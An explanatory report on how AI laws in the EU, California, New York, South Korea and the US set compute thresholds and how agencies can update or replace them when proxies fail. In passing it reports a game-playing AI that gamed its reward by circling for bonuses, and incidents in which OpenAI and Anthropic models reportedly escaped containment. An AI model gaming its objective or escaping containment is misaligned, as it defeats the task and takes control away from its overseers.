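# Horizon scanning, delegated technical updating and falsification triggers in AI regulation

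## Why AI rules drift away from the risks they were written for

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) rest on assumptions about where danger comes from, and the technology can change faster than the laws do. Horizon scanning, delegated technical updating, reviews of threat models and falsification triggers are four methods for keeping the laws in step with the technology. The problem arises because lawmakers can seldom regulate a danger directly. Instead, they attach duties to something officials can count or look up, and trust that it will remain a good sign of which cases are dangerous.

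The European Union, California and New York all use compute thresholds to regulate the most advanced AI models. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a model or its developer takes on extra duties. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The EU's law sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. A chip that performed 10^15 operations a second (a million billion) would need more than 300 years to reach that total, though 10,000 such chips sharing the work perfectly would finish in under twelve days.

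### Why legislators use a proxy

Training compute is harmless by itself, but rules use it as a measurable proxy for the risk lawmakers care about. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the legal research group Institute for Law and AI, illustrates proxies with an example from the philosopher Frederick Schauer. "Speed Limit 55" is easier to follow and enforce than "drive safely", even though some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50. Lawyers would call the speed limit overinclusive because it catches harmless conduct and underinclusive because it misses harmful conduct, but it is still a better rule than "drive safely".

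An added difficulty with AI is that nobody can test a model before it exists. Even afterwards, the full range of its capabilities may become clearer only once it is on the market, according to the European Commission's text of *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory notes that open the EU AI Act of 2024. But developers know their compute budget in advance, because training takes considerable planning and an upfront allocation of compute, according to *Recital 112*, on Mishcon de Reya's site. A company can therefore usually tell early on whether it will cross a compute threshold.

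California's legislature valued the same qualities in SB 53, its 2025 law on advanced AI models (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that a definition covers them, how easily this can be determined, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A definition based on training compute meets all three criteria fairly well, but one based on a test of dangerous capability fails the first because the model can't be tested until it has been trained.

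A proxy needs a risk theory behind it, meaning a claim about what makes AI dangerous. Recital 111 says that "systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities", where a systemic risk is roughly one that could spread widely enough to affect the EU's market or society as a whole. It then treats training compute as "one of the relevant approximations" for capability. The drafters were cautious about using compute this way. They called the threshold "initial", wanted benchmarks to supplement it, and made it only a presumption. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company whose model crosses the threshold may argue that the model lacks such capabilities, and that the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. SB 53 is less flexible. Any foundation model (a broadly trained model that developers can adapt to many tasks) counts as a frontier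 model if its training took more than 10^26 operations.

### Thresholds and lists of uses

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act sets a training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. California's threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and developers above that threshold have further duties if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses both of California's numbers and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

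| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP (presumption of systemic risk) | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| | The same, plus revenue above $500 million | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and review it yearly |
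| New York RAISE Act | The same two thresholds | Nearly the same duties, with 72 hours to report an incident |

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as a third state with a frontier-AI law. The state laws may not last in their present form, because Senate negotiators have drafted a federal bill that would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

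The AI Act also classifies some systems as high-risk by their use, regardless of compute. According to the EU AI Act's *Recital 52*, the danger depends on a system's intended purpose and on how severe and how probable the possible harm is. The EU AI Act's *Annex III* lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections. A small program that filters job applications is therefore on the list, while a giant model that drafts advertising slogans is not. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 6*, a listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task, but a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

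The statute therefore contains two theories of risk, one based on what a model can do and the other on what people use a system for. The list of eight areas of use is also a proxy for likely harm, and it can go out of date when a harmful use appears outside those areas. In July 2026, the amending law described in *Digital Omnibus on AI* postponed the duties for the listed uses by 16 months, a delay that did not change the theory of risk behind them.

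### Stale numbers and failed theories

A rule built on a proxy can go wrong because its number is out of date or because its theory has failed, and the remedies differ. A compute threshold works if most dangerous models fall above some number and most harmless ones fall below it. If technical progress moves that number, the theory still holds and an official only needs to find the new figure. This is recalibration, which means changing a number or a list while keeping the risk theory behind it. But if dangerous and harmless models are mixed together at every level of compute, no number will separate them. Lawmakers then need to replace the risk theory itself, which is called theory revision and usually takes new legislation.

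In 2025 the European Commission carried out a simple recalibration. The AI Act places lighter duties on general-purpose models below the systemic-risk tier, and the Commission needed a rough test for which models count as general-purpose. It first proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, then raised it to 10^23 after a public consultation, according to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two versions. The new threshold still used compute as a proxy for generality. The Commission made the change before its guidelines were final, when few people had yet planned around the lower number.

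The Institute for Law and AI cites the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 as an example of a law based on a failed theory. Congress expected people to copy music at home on digital audio tape recorders, so it required makers of digital recording equipment to build royalties into the price. The Act's definitions left out recordings stored on computer hard drives. The tape recorders never became common in homes, and people began to copy music through their computers. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early mp3 player, a federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover the device. The law was obsolete in less than six years. Changing the royalty rate would not have fixed it, because Congress had wrongly predicted which machines people would use.

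The Institute calls such failures governance misspecification, which occurs when a legal rule relies unsuccessfully on proxy terms or metrics. The word "misspecification" comes from AI research. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that this would lead it to finish the race. The program learned to drive in circles, collecting the same bonuses repeatedly, and never finished. A legislature that writes a proxy into law takes a similar risk, because companies and engineers may satisfy the proxy without serving the law's purpose.

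American export controls on supercomputers failed in both ways in turn. The government wanted to keep powerful computers away from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. It defined a supercomputer by speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), with a threshold of 195 in 1991. Ordinary computers then got faster, foreign manufacturers sold them freely, and the controls cost American companies business while protecting little. The Clinton administration raised the threshold to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999, and then three times in 2000, ending at 85,000, more than 400 times the 1991 level.

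Meanwhile, engineers had learned to link large numbers of commercially available computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. A buyer could now exceed any limit by purchasing enough machines that each fell below it, so the speed of a single machine no longer measured a country's computing power. Yet the MTOPS controls stayed in force until 2006, and the Institute estimates that they were badly misspecified for nearly seven years. By that estimate, all three increases in 2000 came after the measure had stopped tracking the danger. Officials were updating the limit faster than ever, which could easily have made the rule look well maintained to outsiders.

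The Institute chose its cases to illustrate the problem and does not estimate how often technology rules fail in this way, but it expects compute thresholds for AI to come under the same pressure. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a basic image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, fell from $1,000 to $5. As training gets cheaper, there is reason to raise a fixed threshold because it covers more developers, including unremarkable ones, but also reason to lower it because the models below it become more capable.

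An official told only to keep the threshold "up to date" would not know whether to raise or lower it, because that depends on the theory behind it. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold as those models improve. SB 53 is less clear. It defines catastrophic risk in absolute terms, such as a model materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. But the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations are meant to keep the term "frontier model" matched to the current frontier. If the frontier moves up tenfold and the threshold follows, a model capable of such harm could fall outside the law without having become any safer. The legislature partly anticipated this when it found that models behind the frontier may one day pose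 significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be needed.

### Early choices and later corrections

Errors of this sort are easiest to fix early, before people have built much on the first theory. Drawing on the history of the internet, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) warned in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which preceded SB 53, that early choices can create "enduring path dependencies". The American thresholds already show some path dependence. Governor Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*), and New York adopted California's definitions nearly word for word. New York had earlier used compute to decide which developers were large, but it replaced that test with California's revenue figure (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*).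 The state is also creating an office to administer the law, and the large developers who meet the definition will pay for it. Those developers must also write safety frameworks and review them every year. Before long, both the regulator and the developers have staff and budgets committed to work that presupposes the first theory. Shared definitions spare companies from meeting a different standard in each state, and Bommasani and colleagues favour harmonization for that reason. But a mistaken theory would then be written into several states' laws at once, and each legislature would have to be persuaded separately to change it.

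*Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 article in a Harvard law journal, opposes passing a new statute for each technological threat, arguing that "however fast technology may move, the law must not chase it". There are precedents for regulating without proxies such as thresholds. The Institute for Law and AI points to the Sherman Act, the foundation of American antitrust law, which declares any combination in restraint of trade illegal. A comparable ban on "unreasonably dangerous models" would not need updating as technology changed, but it would bring back the uncertainty that thresholds exist to remove, because developers could not be sure before an expensive training run whether the law applied to them.

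Legislators who keep using proxies need a way to tell when those proxies stop working. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and recommend mechanisms for revising or replacing the metrics as well as the threshold values. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, goes further. It criticises the usual response to a failing measure, building a better one, because that treats each failure as a local technical problem. The article calls for oversight that can detect when its own instruments are losing accuracy.

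Four tools can help when a figure in an AI rule becomes outdated or the theory behind the rule fails. Delegated powers let an agency change a number or a list without a new law, which can fix an outdated figure but rarely a failed theory. Horizon scanning, the organised search for early signs of developments that may matter to policy, can find evidence of either problem, but somebody else must then act on it. Threat models are structured accounts of who or what could cause a harm, by what route and with what capability. Required reviews of these models can expose either problem because officials or developers must re-examine the reasoning behind the rule. A falsification trigger is an observation, named in advance, that counts as refuting the theory and sets off a stated consequence. It addresses failed theories, while agencies use delegated powers for routine changes to numbers.

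## How the European Commission can change the AI Act's thresholds and lists

The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and parts of its lists, without a new law. It does this by delegated act, a measure that amends or supplements non-essential parts of a law and takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, objects. The Commission has held this power since August 2024. It does not appear to have used it on the threshold, although governments, companies and well-known researchers have asked for an update.

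### The steps of a delegated act

The Commission's power to change the AI Act's thresholds and lists rests on Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the EU's two founding treaties. A law may let the Commission supplement or amend "certain non-essential elements" of that law, but the legislature must decide the essential ones. The law must also define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. Several articles of the AI Act specify what the Commission may change, and Article 97 sets out one procedure for all of them. In July 2026, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* added some new powers and restated most of that procedure.

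The Commission first drafts the delegated act and consults experts from the member states. Parliament and the Council receive the documents at the same time as those experts and can send their own experts to the meetings. The AI Board, in which representatives of the member states advise on the AI Act, also discusses draft delegated acts, according to the European Commission's page on the Board. Nobody consulted at this stage can block the draft. The Commission then adopts the delegated act and notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time.

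The European Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend the period by another three. The act enters into force if neither objects in that time, or earlier if both tell the Commission that they will not object. Either institution can reject the act but not amend it. Under the EU treaties, rejection requires the votes of more than half of all members of Parliament, not just of those present, or a reinforced qualified majority in the Council, which means at least 72% of the member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

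Article 97 grants the Commission most of these powers for five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on them at least nine months before that period ends, so by about the start of November 2028. The powers then renew for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end. Either can also revoke a power at any time, but this does not affect acts already in force.

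### What the Commission may change

Six of these powers affect which models and systems fall under the Act's stricter duties.

| Article | What the Commission may change | Legal test |
|---|---|---|
| 51(3) | The compute threshold, and the benchmarks and indicators that supplement it | The change is necessary for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art |
| 52(4) | The criteria in Annex XIII for designating a single model | The change specifies or updates the existing criteria |
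| 7(1) | High-risk uses in Annex III: add or modify | The use lies in one of the eight listed areas, and its risk is at least as great as that of uses already listed |
| 7(3) | High-risk uses in Annex III: remove | The use no longer poses a significant risk, and removing it does not lower overall protection |
| 6(6) | Conditions that exempt a listed system: add or modify | Concrete and reliable evidence shows that some listed systems pose no significant risk |
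| 6(7) | Conditions that exempt a listed system: delete | Concrete and reliable evidence shows that protection would otherwise fall |

The Commission can add a use to the high-risk list in Annex III if it belongs to an area already listed there and its likely harm is at least as great as that of the uses already covered. For example, Annex III covers AI that assesses risk and sets prices for life and health insurance. If insurers began to use similar systems for home insurance, the Commission could argue that this belongs to the same area, essential services, and then assess whether the likely harm is as great. Article 7 lists eleven factors for it to consider, including how widely people use the system, whether it has already caused harm, whether the people affected can opt out, and how easily someone can correct a wrong result.

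Removing a use from the list is harder than adding one. The Commission must show that the use no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it will not lower the overall level of protection under EU law. The rules on exemptions also favour wider coverage. The Commission *may* add a condition that exempts more systems, but it *must* delete one if the evidence shows that deletion is necessary to maintain protection. This makes the list easier to extend than to shorten, which suits a legislature that worried more about missing harmful uses than about unnecessary regulation.

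However, the Commission can add uses to the list only within its eight existing areas. In November 2026 the Act's Advisory Forum, a group of outside stakeholders, discussed AI companions as a possible subject for its work (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A chatbot that made lonely users dependent on it would not obviously belong to employment, education, law enforcement or any of the other areas. Even if the Commission concluded that such chatbots were as dangerous as the uses on the list, it would need Parliament and the Council to create a ninth area.

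The Commission can also use its guidelines, rather than a delegated act, to affect which models cross the compute threshold, because the guidelines explain which computation developers should count. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission to exclude the computation used to generate synthetic data, which is training material that an AI model produces. It argued that developers discard much of this material and cannot isolate the computation behind the part they keep. Counting this computation could determine whether a model close to 10^25 FLOP crosses the threshold.

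### What needs new legislation

Article 97 lists every provision under which the Commission may adopt delegated acts. Article 5, which contains the Act's outright prohibitions, is not among them, so the Commission cannot update those prohibitions itself. When "nudification" apps spread, the EU had to pass an amendment to ban these tools, which produce realistic nude images of real people without their consent. The recitals of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* attribute the ban to "technological and societal developments" since the Act's adoption.

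The rest of the amendment illustrates what else the Commission cannot change. Parliament and the Council used it to narrow the definition of a safety component, move machinery into a lighter regime and postpone the duties for high-risk systems. The Commission also cannot create a third tier of general-purpose models, rewrite the duties of the top tier or change the definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks specific to "high-impact capabilities". If researchers found that the main danger came from large numbers of modest models working together, the Commission could not amend the definition to include it.

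New legislation need not be much slower than a delegated act. The Commission published its proposal for the amendment on 19 November 2025, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), and the final law entered into force on 27 July 2026, just over eight months later. A delegated act can spend three to six months in the objection period alone, after months of preparation. But a delegated act that changes a single number is more predictable, because Parliament and the Council can only accept or reject it, whereas they can rewrite any part of a proposed statute or add new subjects to it.

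### Could another measure replace compute?

A harder case would arise if the Commission kept the top tier but stopped using training compute to identify it. This would go further than changing the number, but not as far as changing the theory behind the law. The act would have to fit the wording of Article 51(3) and could not alter the essential elements that the treaty reserves for the legislature.

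The EU AI Act lets the Commission "amend the thresholds" in the first two paragraphs of Article 51 and "supplement benchmarks and indicators". In a 2016 case about a fund for transport and energy networks, the EU's Court of Justice held that a power to amend lets the Commission change or repeal what the legislature wrote, while a power to supplement only lets it fill in details. The Commission can therefore change the compute threshold of 10^25 to another figure and add benchmarks alongside it. Replacing compute with a different measure is harder to describe as amending a threshold.

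The Commission could argue that its power to amend the thresholds in Article 51(1) might allow it to set a benchmark score as a separate threshold. That paragraph contains no number. It places a model in the top tier if the model has high-impact capabilities, which officials evaluate with suitable tools, "including indicators and benchmarks". On this argument, the power to amend thresholds in that paragraph would have no effect unless the Commission could add one.

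Whether the treaty allows a new measure is a separate question, and the answer probably depends on which measure the Commission chooses. In a 2012 case about patrols at the EU's sea borders, the Court held that rules are essential if making them requires political choices between conflicting interests. The legislature has already chosen capability as the basis of the top tier, and training compute only creates a presumption about capability. Replacing compute with a better measure of capability would not change that choice, so it could plausibly count as non-essential. But a threshold based on a company's revenue would put duties on different companies for a different reason, which looks like a choice for Parliament and the Council.

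The industry submission suggested a more modest change. It accepted compute as an imperfect proxy for now, but asked that companies have the option of using their model's measured performance on a capability test instead. It argued against relying entirely on benchmarks because they go out of date quickly and developers have no standard way of using them. Adding such a test beside the compute threshold fits the wording of Article 51(3) much better than abolishing the threshold would.

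### Designating or exempting a single model

If a model falls below the threshold but seems dangerous, the Commission can also designate it as a model with systemic risk without adopting a delegated act. It can do this on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It must find, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those of the top tier.

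Besides training compute, those criteria cover the number of parameters (the adjustable values that a model learns in training), the quality or size of the training data, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its benchmark results, its autonomy and the tools it can use. They also cover its reach. Annex XIII presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission may therefore also weigh evidence on the theory that a model's danger comes partly from how many people depend on it. It can update the criteria by delegated act, but it has to apply them model by model and cannot turn them into an automatic rule like the compute threshold.

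A developer whose model crosses the threshold can try to rebut the presumption that it poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can attach arguments that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For example, a developer that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that turned out to be poor at reasoning, coding and using tools could present the test results and ask for an exemption. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the top tier. A developer whose model the Commission has designated may ask for a reassessment after six months, but it needs new, objective reasons.

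The developer bears the burden of proof for a model above the threshold, but the Commission must find a model below it and make the case itself. The scientific panel could have helped from August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models began to apply, but the Commission appointed the panel's experts only in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

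The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current. Neither the Commission's summary of the panel's November meeting nor its *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) mentions any designation. This is only weak evidence that the Commission has made none, because neither summary was meant to list designations. The enforcement work described in the summary of the panel's meeting concerns requests for information, including questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models escaped containment.

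### The attempts to update 10^25

The industry submission on the Commission's draft guidelines recommended raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, ideally before 2 August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. It called the existing threshold "too blunt" and said that it covered less capable models than the legislature had intended.

The Commission seemed to be preparing a change. At the end of July 2025 it planned to use an AI Board meeting on 18 September to brief the member states on updating the threshold, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the regulatory news service MLex in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher known for warning about the technology's dangers, supported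 a revision together with a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already allows developers to rebut the presumption, so the experts probably wanted a more developed procedure. The Commission preferred to handle the threshold separately from its wider plan to simplify the EU's digital rules.

The European Commission lists no Board meeting in September 2025. At the next meeting, on 24 October, members heard about the first months of applying the rules for general-purpose models, according to ERTICO's *AI strategy and implementation of the AI Act*, a repost of the Commission's summary. The promised briefing may have been part of that update. Two weeks earlier, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, had published six reports on general-purpose models. Their subjects included compute thresholds, as Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2025) noted, so the Commission had technical work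 to draw on.

The simplification proposal followed in November 2025, and the resulting law did not amend Article 51. This was consistent with the Commission's wish to handle the threshold separately, but it meant that any change to the threshold now depended on a delegated act.

In February 2026 the Commission drew up an internal list of the measures it wanted to adopt under the AI Act that year. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarised the list from an internal note seen by MLex. The priorities included a review of the compute threshold, although a measure on enforcement procedure came first. But the Commission had "de-prioritised" the criteria for systemic risk, which might identify dangerous models by means other than compute, and did not make clear whether it might still adopt them in 2026.

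By April the Commission had still not committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months. Bertuzzi called the issue an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market, and noted that the threshold reflected technology from two and a half years earlier.

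The rules on general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported, with the threshold still at 10^25. Three weeks later the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Article 51 still gave 10^25 at the start of September. If the Commission sent Parliament and the Council an act changing the threshold after that date, it could hardly be in force by early December unless both had waived their right to object. The Commission's summary of the Board's meeting on 18 November describes a discussion of new AI capabilities and incidents but mentions no change to the threshold. The original number therefore very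 probably still applies in December 2026.

The AI Act gives the Commission little reason to act quickly. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts "when necessary", but sets no date by which it must decide whether a change is necessary. The 2026 amendment does set a deadline, 2 August 2027, for a different set of delegated acts, on overlaps between the AI Act and product safety law.

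### Raising the threshold or leaving it

The Act's purpose is the best argument for a higher threshold. An explanatory document from the European Commission says that the threshold should capture the most advanced models, and that updates should ensure it "continues to single out" such models as technology advances. The document also says that only a handful of companies develop models with systemic risk, and that training a model at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros. If tens of models exceed the threshold, many of them well behind the leaders, the top tier no longer singles out the most advanced models.

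The number of models in the top tier also matters because the regulator is small. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit's staff at 36. They should read the notifications and safety documents for every model in the tier, so unremarkable models leave them less time for dangerous ones. A threshold of 10^26 would also match the figure in California and New York, so developers could plan for a single threshold.

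The industry submission also argued that the draft guidelines could discourage small safety improvements. Under the guidelines, the computation for an original model and for later modifications could count together. A company adapting a model just below 10^25 FLOP might therefore avoid a minor safety improvement that would push the model above the threshold. This is a real defect, but raising the threshold to 10^26 would only move it to models just below the new threshold. Changing how developers count modifications would address it more directly.

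The argument for keeping the threshold at 10^25 FLOP is that a model trained with that much compute today can be considerably more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2023, when the negotiators settled on the figure. A model that can help an attacker break into a power grid is no less dangerous because other models are more capable. If the threshold rose to 10^26 FLOP, providers of models between the two figures would no longer have to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents or keep them secure, unless the Commission designated the models individually.

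Article 51(3) does not settle whether the threshold should be raised or lowered. Of its two examples of technological change, increased hardware efficiency is a reason to raise the threshold and algorithmic improvement is a reason to lower it. The requirement that thresholds "reflect the state of the art" favours raising it overall. However, this is an argument about what the law says, and it does not show that the models excluded by a higher threshold would be harmless.

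Events in 2026 have made relaxing the threshold harder to defend in public. In an open letter that Uuk summarised, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell told EU leaders that the newest models had acquired dangerous cyberattack abilities, and called for full enforcement of the existing rules. But their evidence concerns the most advanced models, which a threshold of 10^26 would presumably still cover. It has little bearing on the models that a higher threshold would leave out.

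The letter also points out that the heaviest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute use. This weakness exists at any threshold, but it would matter more at a higher one. At a threshold of 10^25, the developer of a moderately large model must notify the Commission and supply evidence if it wants an exemption. At 10^26, the Commission would have to identify dangerous models below the threshold itself, with help from a scientific panel that has only just started work.

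The wording of the Act gives a stronger case for raising the threshold than for keeping it. But that case assumes that the Commission will designate dangerous models below the new threshold, and the Commission has not yet shown that it can do so reliably. Until it has, it would be safer to leave the threshold at 10^25 and make it easier for developers of harmless models to rebut the presumption, even though this would take up time for both those developers and the regulator.

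## Who may update the definitions in American and Korean law

The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold unless Parliament or the Council objects. No California agency can change the state's threshold of 10^26 operations, because the Department of Technology may only advise the legislature. New York has created an office that can write rules, but it probably can't use them to change the law's definitions. South Korea's government sets the country's threshold by decree. A 2023 executive order gave the US Secretary of Commerce wider power than any of these bodies, but the next president revoked the order.

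| Law | Who updates it | What they can change | Who else must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Department of Technology | Nothing; it recommends new definitions every year | The legislature and governor, by passing a new law |
| New York RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Rules that implement the Act, probably not its thresholds | The legislature and governor, for the definitions |
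| South Korea's AI Basic Act | The government, by presidential decree | The compute threshold | The cabinet deliberates; the National Assembly does not vote |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023–2025) | Secretary of Commerce | All the technical conditions for reporting | Nobody outside the executive branch |

### California's yearly recommendations

Under the updating provision of SB 53, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations to the legislature on the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, and the legislature has no duty to respond.

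The department must weigh the three practical qualities that make compute attractive as a proxy: advance notice, simplicity and outside verification. It must also weigh the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, as well as similar thresholds in international standards or federal law. If a federal law or regulation defines the same term, the department must align with it as far as SB 53's purposes allow. For example, if Congress chose a threshold of 10^27, the department would have to recommend 10^27 unless it could show that this defeated the purpose of the California law.

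The department may recommend criteria based on a model's capabilities instead of compute, according to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025). But section 22757.14 requires the new definition of "frontier model" to cover models at the frontier of AI development, and that of "large frontier developer" to cover developers with ample resources. The department can therefore propose a better way to identify the most advanced models, but its task does not include considering whether those are the right models to regulate.

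The California Department of Technology invited comments on each definition through an online form and agreed to review only those received before June 1, 2026. It reserved the right to publish them with the commenters' names, but it is unclear whether it has. The official register of reports that agencies owe the legislature (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*) listed no filing as of August 2026. The deadline for the first report is now less than four weeks away.

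### Why California dropped the Attorney General's power

California's legislators considered stronger updating powers twice, including in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have created a Board of Frontier Models that could update by regulation which models the law covered. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it focused only on the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that "adaptability is critical" in regulating such a new technology.

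SB 53 originally gave the power to the state's Attorney General. Under the July 2025 version, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed that month, the Attorney General could redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027. The Attorney General would use nearly the same five factors that now guide the Department of Technology, and the new definition could be based on capabilities or money instead of compute. However, the Attorney General could not extend the law to developers who had fewer resources or were well behind the frontier. If such developers seemed to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to report this promptly to the legislature and propose a way to manage it.

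By September the bill's author had replaced this power with yearly advice from the Department of Technology. The committee's September analysis lists the change among several made "to address opposition concerns", along with dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. It does not name which opponents asked for this change, but a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had criticized the power at length in July.

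The coalition accepted that the law needed to adapt, but objected that an official without technical expertise would decide who had to obey it, without enough public input or oversight by legislators. The committee's July analysis reprints this objection. The coalition also pointed out that the bill allowed the Attorney General to act every year but did not require it, so a definition could go unexamined for five years. It thought that an annual review by a legislative committee might work better, or that the law could refer to future national or international benchmarks.

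The final law fixed the drafting weakness by requiring the Department of Technology to review the definitions every year. But the department is not an obvious source of expertise on catastrophic risk either, as its established job is to approve and oversee the state's own IT projects. The amendment also removed the duty to report promptly on dangerous developers outside the law's scope, and section 22757.14 has no equivalent. This was a real loss because the duty was the only part of the updating provision that dealt with a failure of the risk theory, and it did so without giving the Attorney General power over any company.

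### New York's rulemaking office

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The March 2026 amendment brought the definitions into line with California's and gave a new office in the Department of Financial Services the power to make rules. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that no California agency has this power to the same extent. The office, called DIGIT, has already opened registration for large frontier developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

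DIGIT's power probably does not reach the definitions. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes it as a power to adopt rules that implement the Act's provisions. Under such a power, DIGIT could explain how to count operations toward the 10^26 threshold, but changing the threshold to 10^27 would amend the Act. The bill behind the amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, supports this reading. It puts the 10^26 and $500 million revenue figures in the statute itself and does not say that the office may set others. It also requires DIGIT to publish a yearly report from January 2028 that includes "recommended updates to this article, if any", which suggests that DIGIT cannot make those updates itself.

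DIGIT can extend some of developers' duties, but it cannot change which companies are regulated. Pozza and colleagues quote a power to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", for instance about what happened after a safety incident. New York's delegation is roughly the opposite of the EU's, which lets the European Commission change which models fall in the top tier but not rewrite the duties there.

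The March amendment also narrowed the law in a way that DIGIT probably cannot reverse. According to Cooley, the original Act covered any model that a developer made by knowledge distillation from a frontier model. Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", which can preserve much of the teacher's ability at far lower cost. The amendment deleted this clause. A student trained with 10^25 operations from a teacher trained with 3 × 10^26 is therefore no longer a frontier model under the Act, however capable it is.

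### Updating by decree and by executive order

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026, imposes safety duties on AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches a threshold. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and must be able to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The Act leaves the threshold to the government, which set it at 10^26 FLOP by presidential decree. The decree also added further conditions, so compute alone does not bring a system under these duties.

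To change a decree in Korea, the responsible ministry publishes a draft for comment, the cabinet deliberates on it and the president issues it, with no vote in the National Assembly. The government could therefore raise the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 within months. It could not use a decree to replace compute with a benchmark score, because the Act itself names cumulative compute as the measure. The legislature has therefore delegated little more than the power to recalibrate the threshold.

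President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 delegated much more. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry's role in national defence, to make companies report on their most powerful models and on large computing clusters. The initial threshold for models was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. These figures applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions, which the order required the Secretary to update regularly. The order did not tie those conditions to compute, so the Secretary could have chosen another measure.

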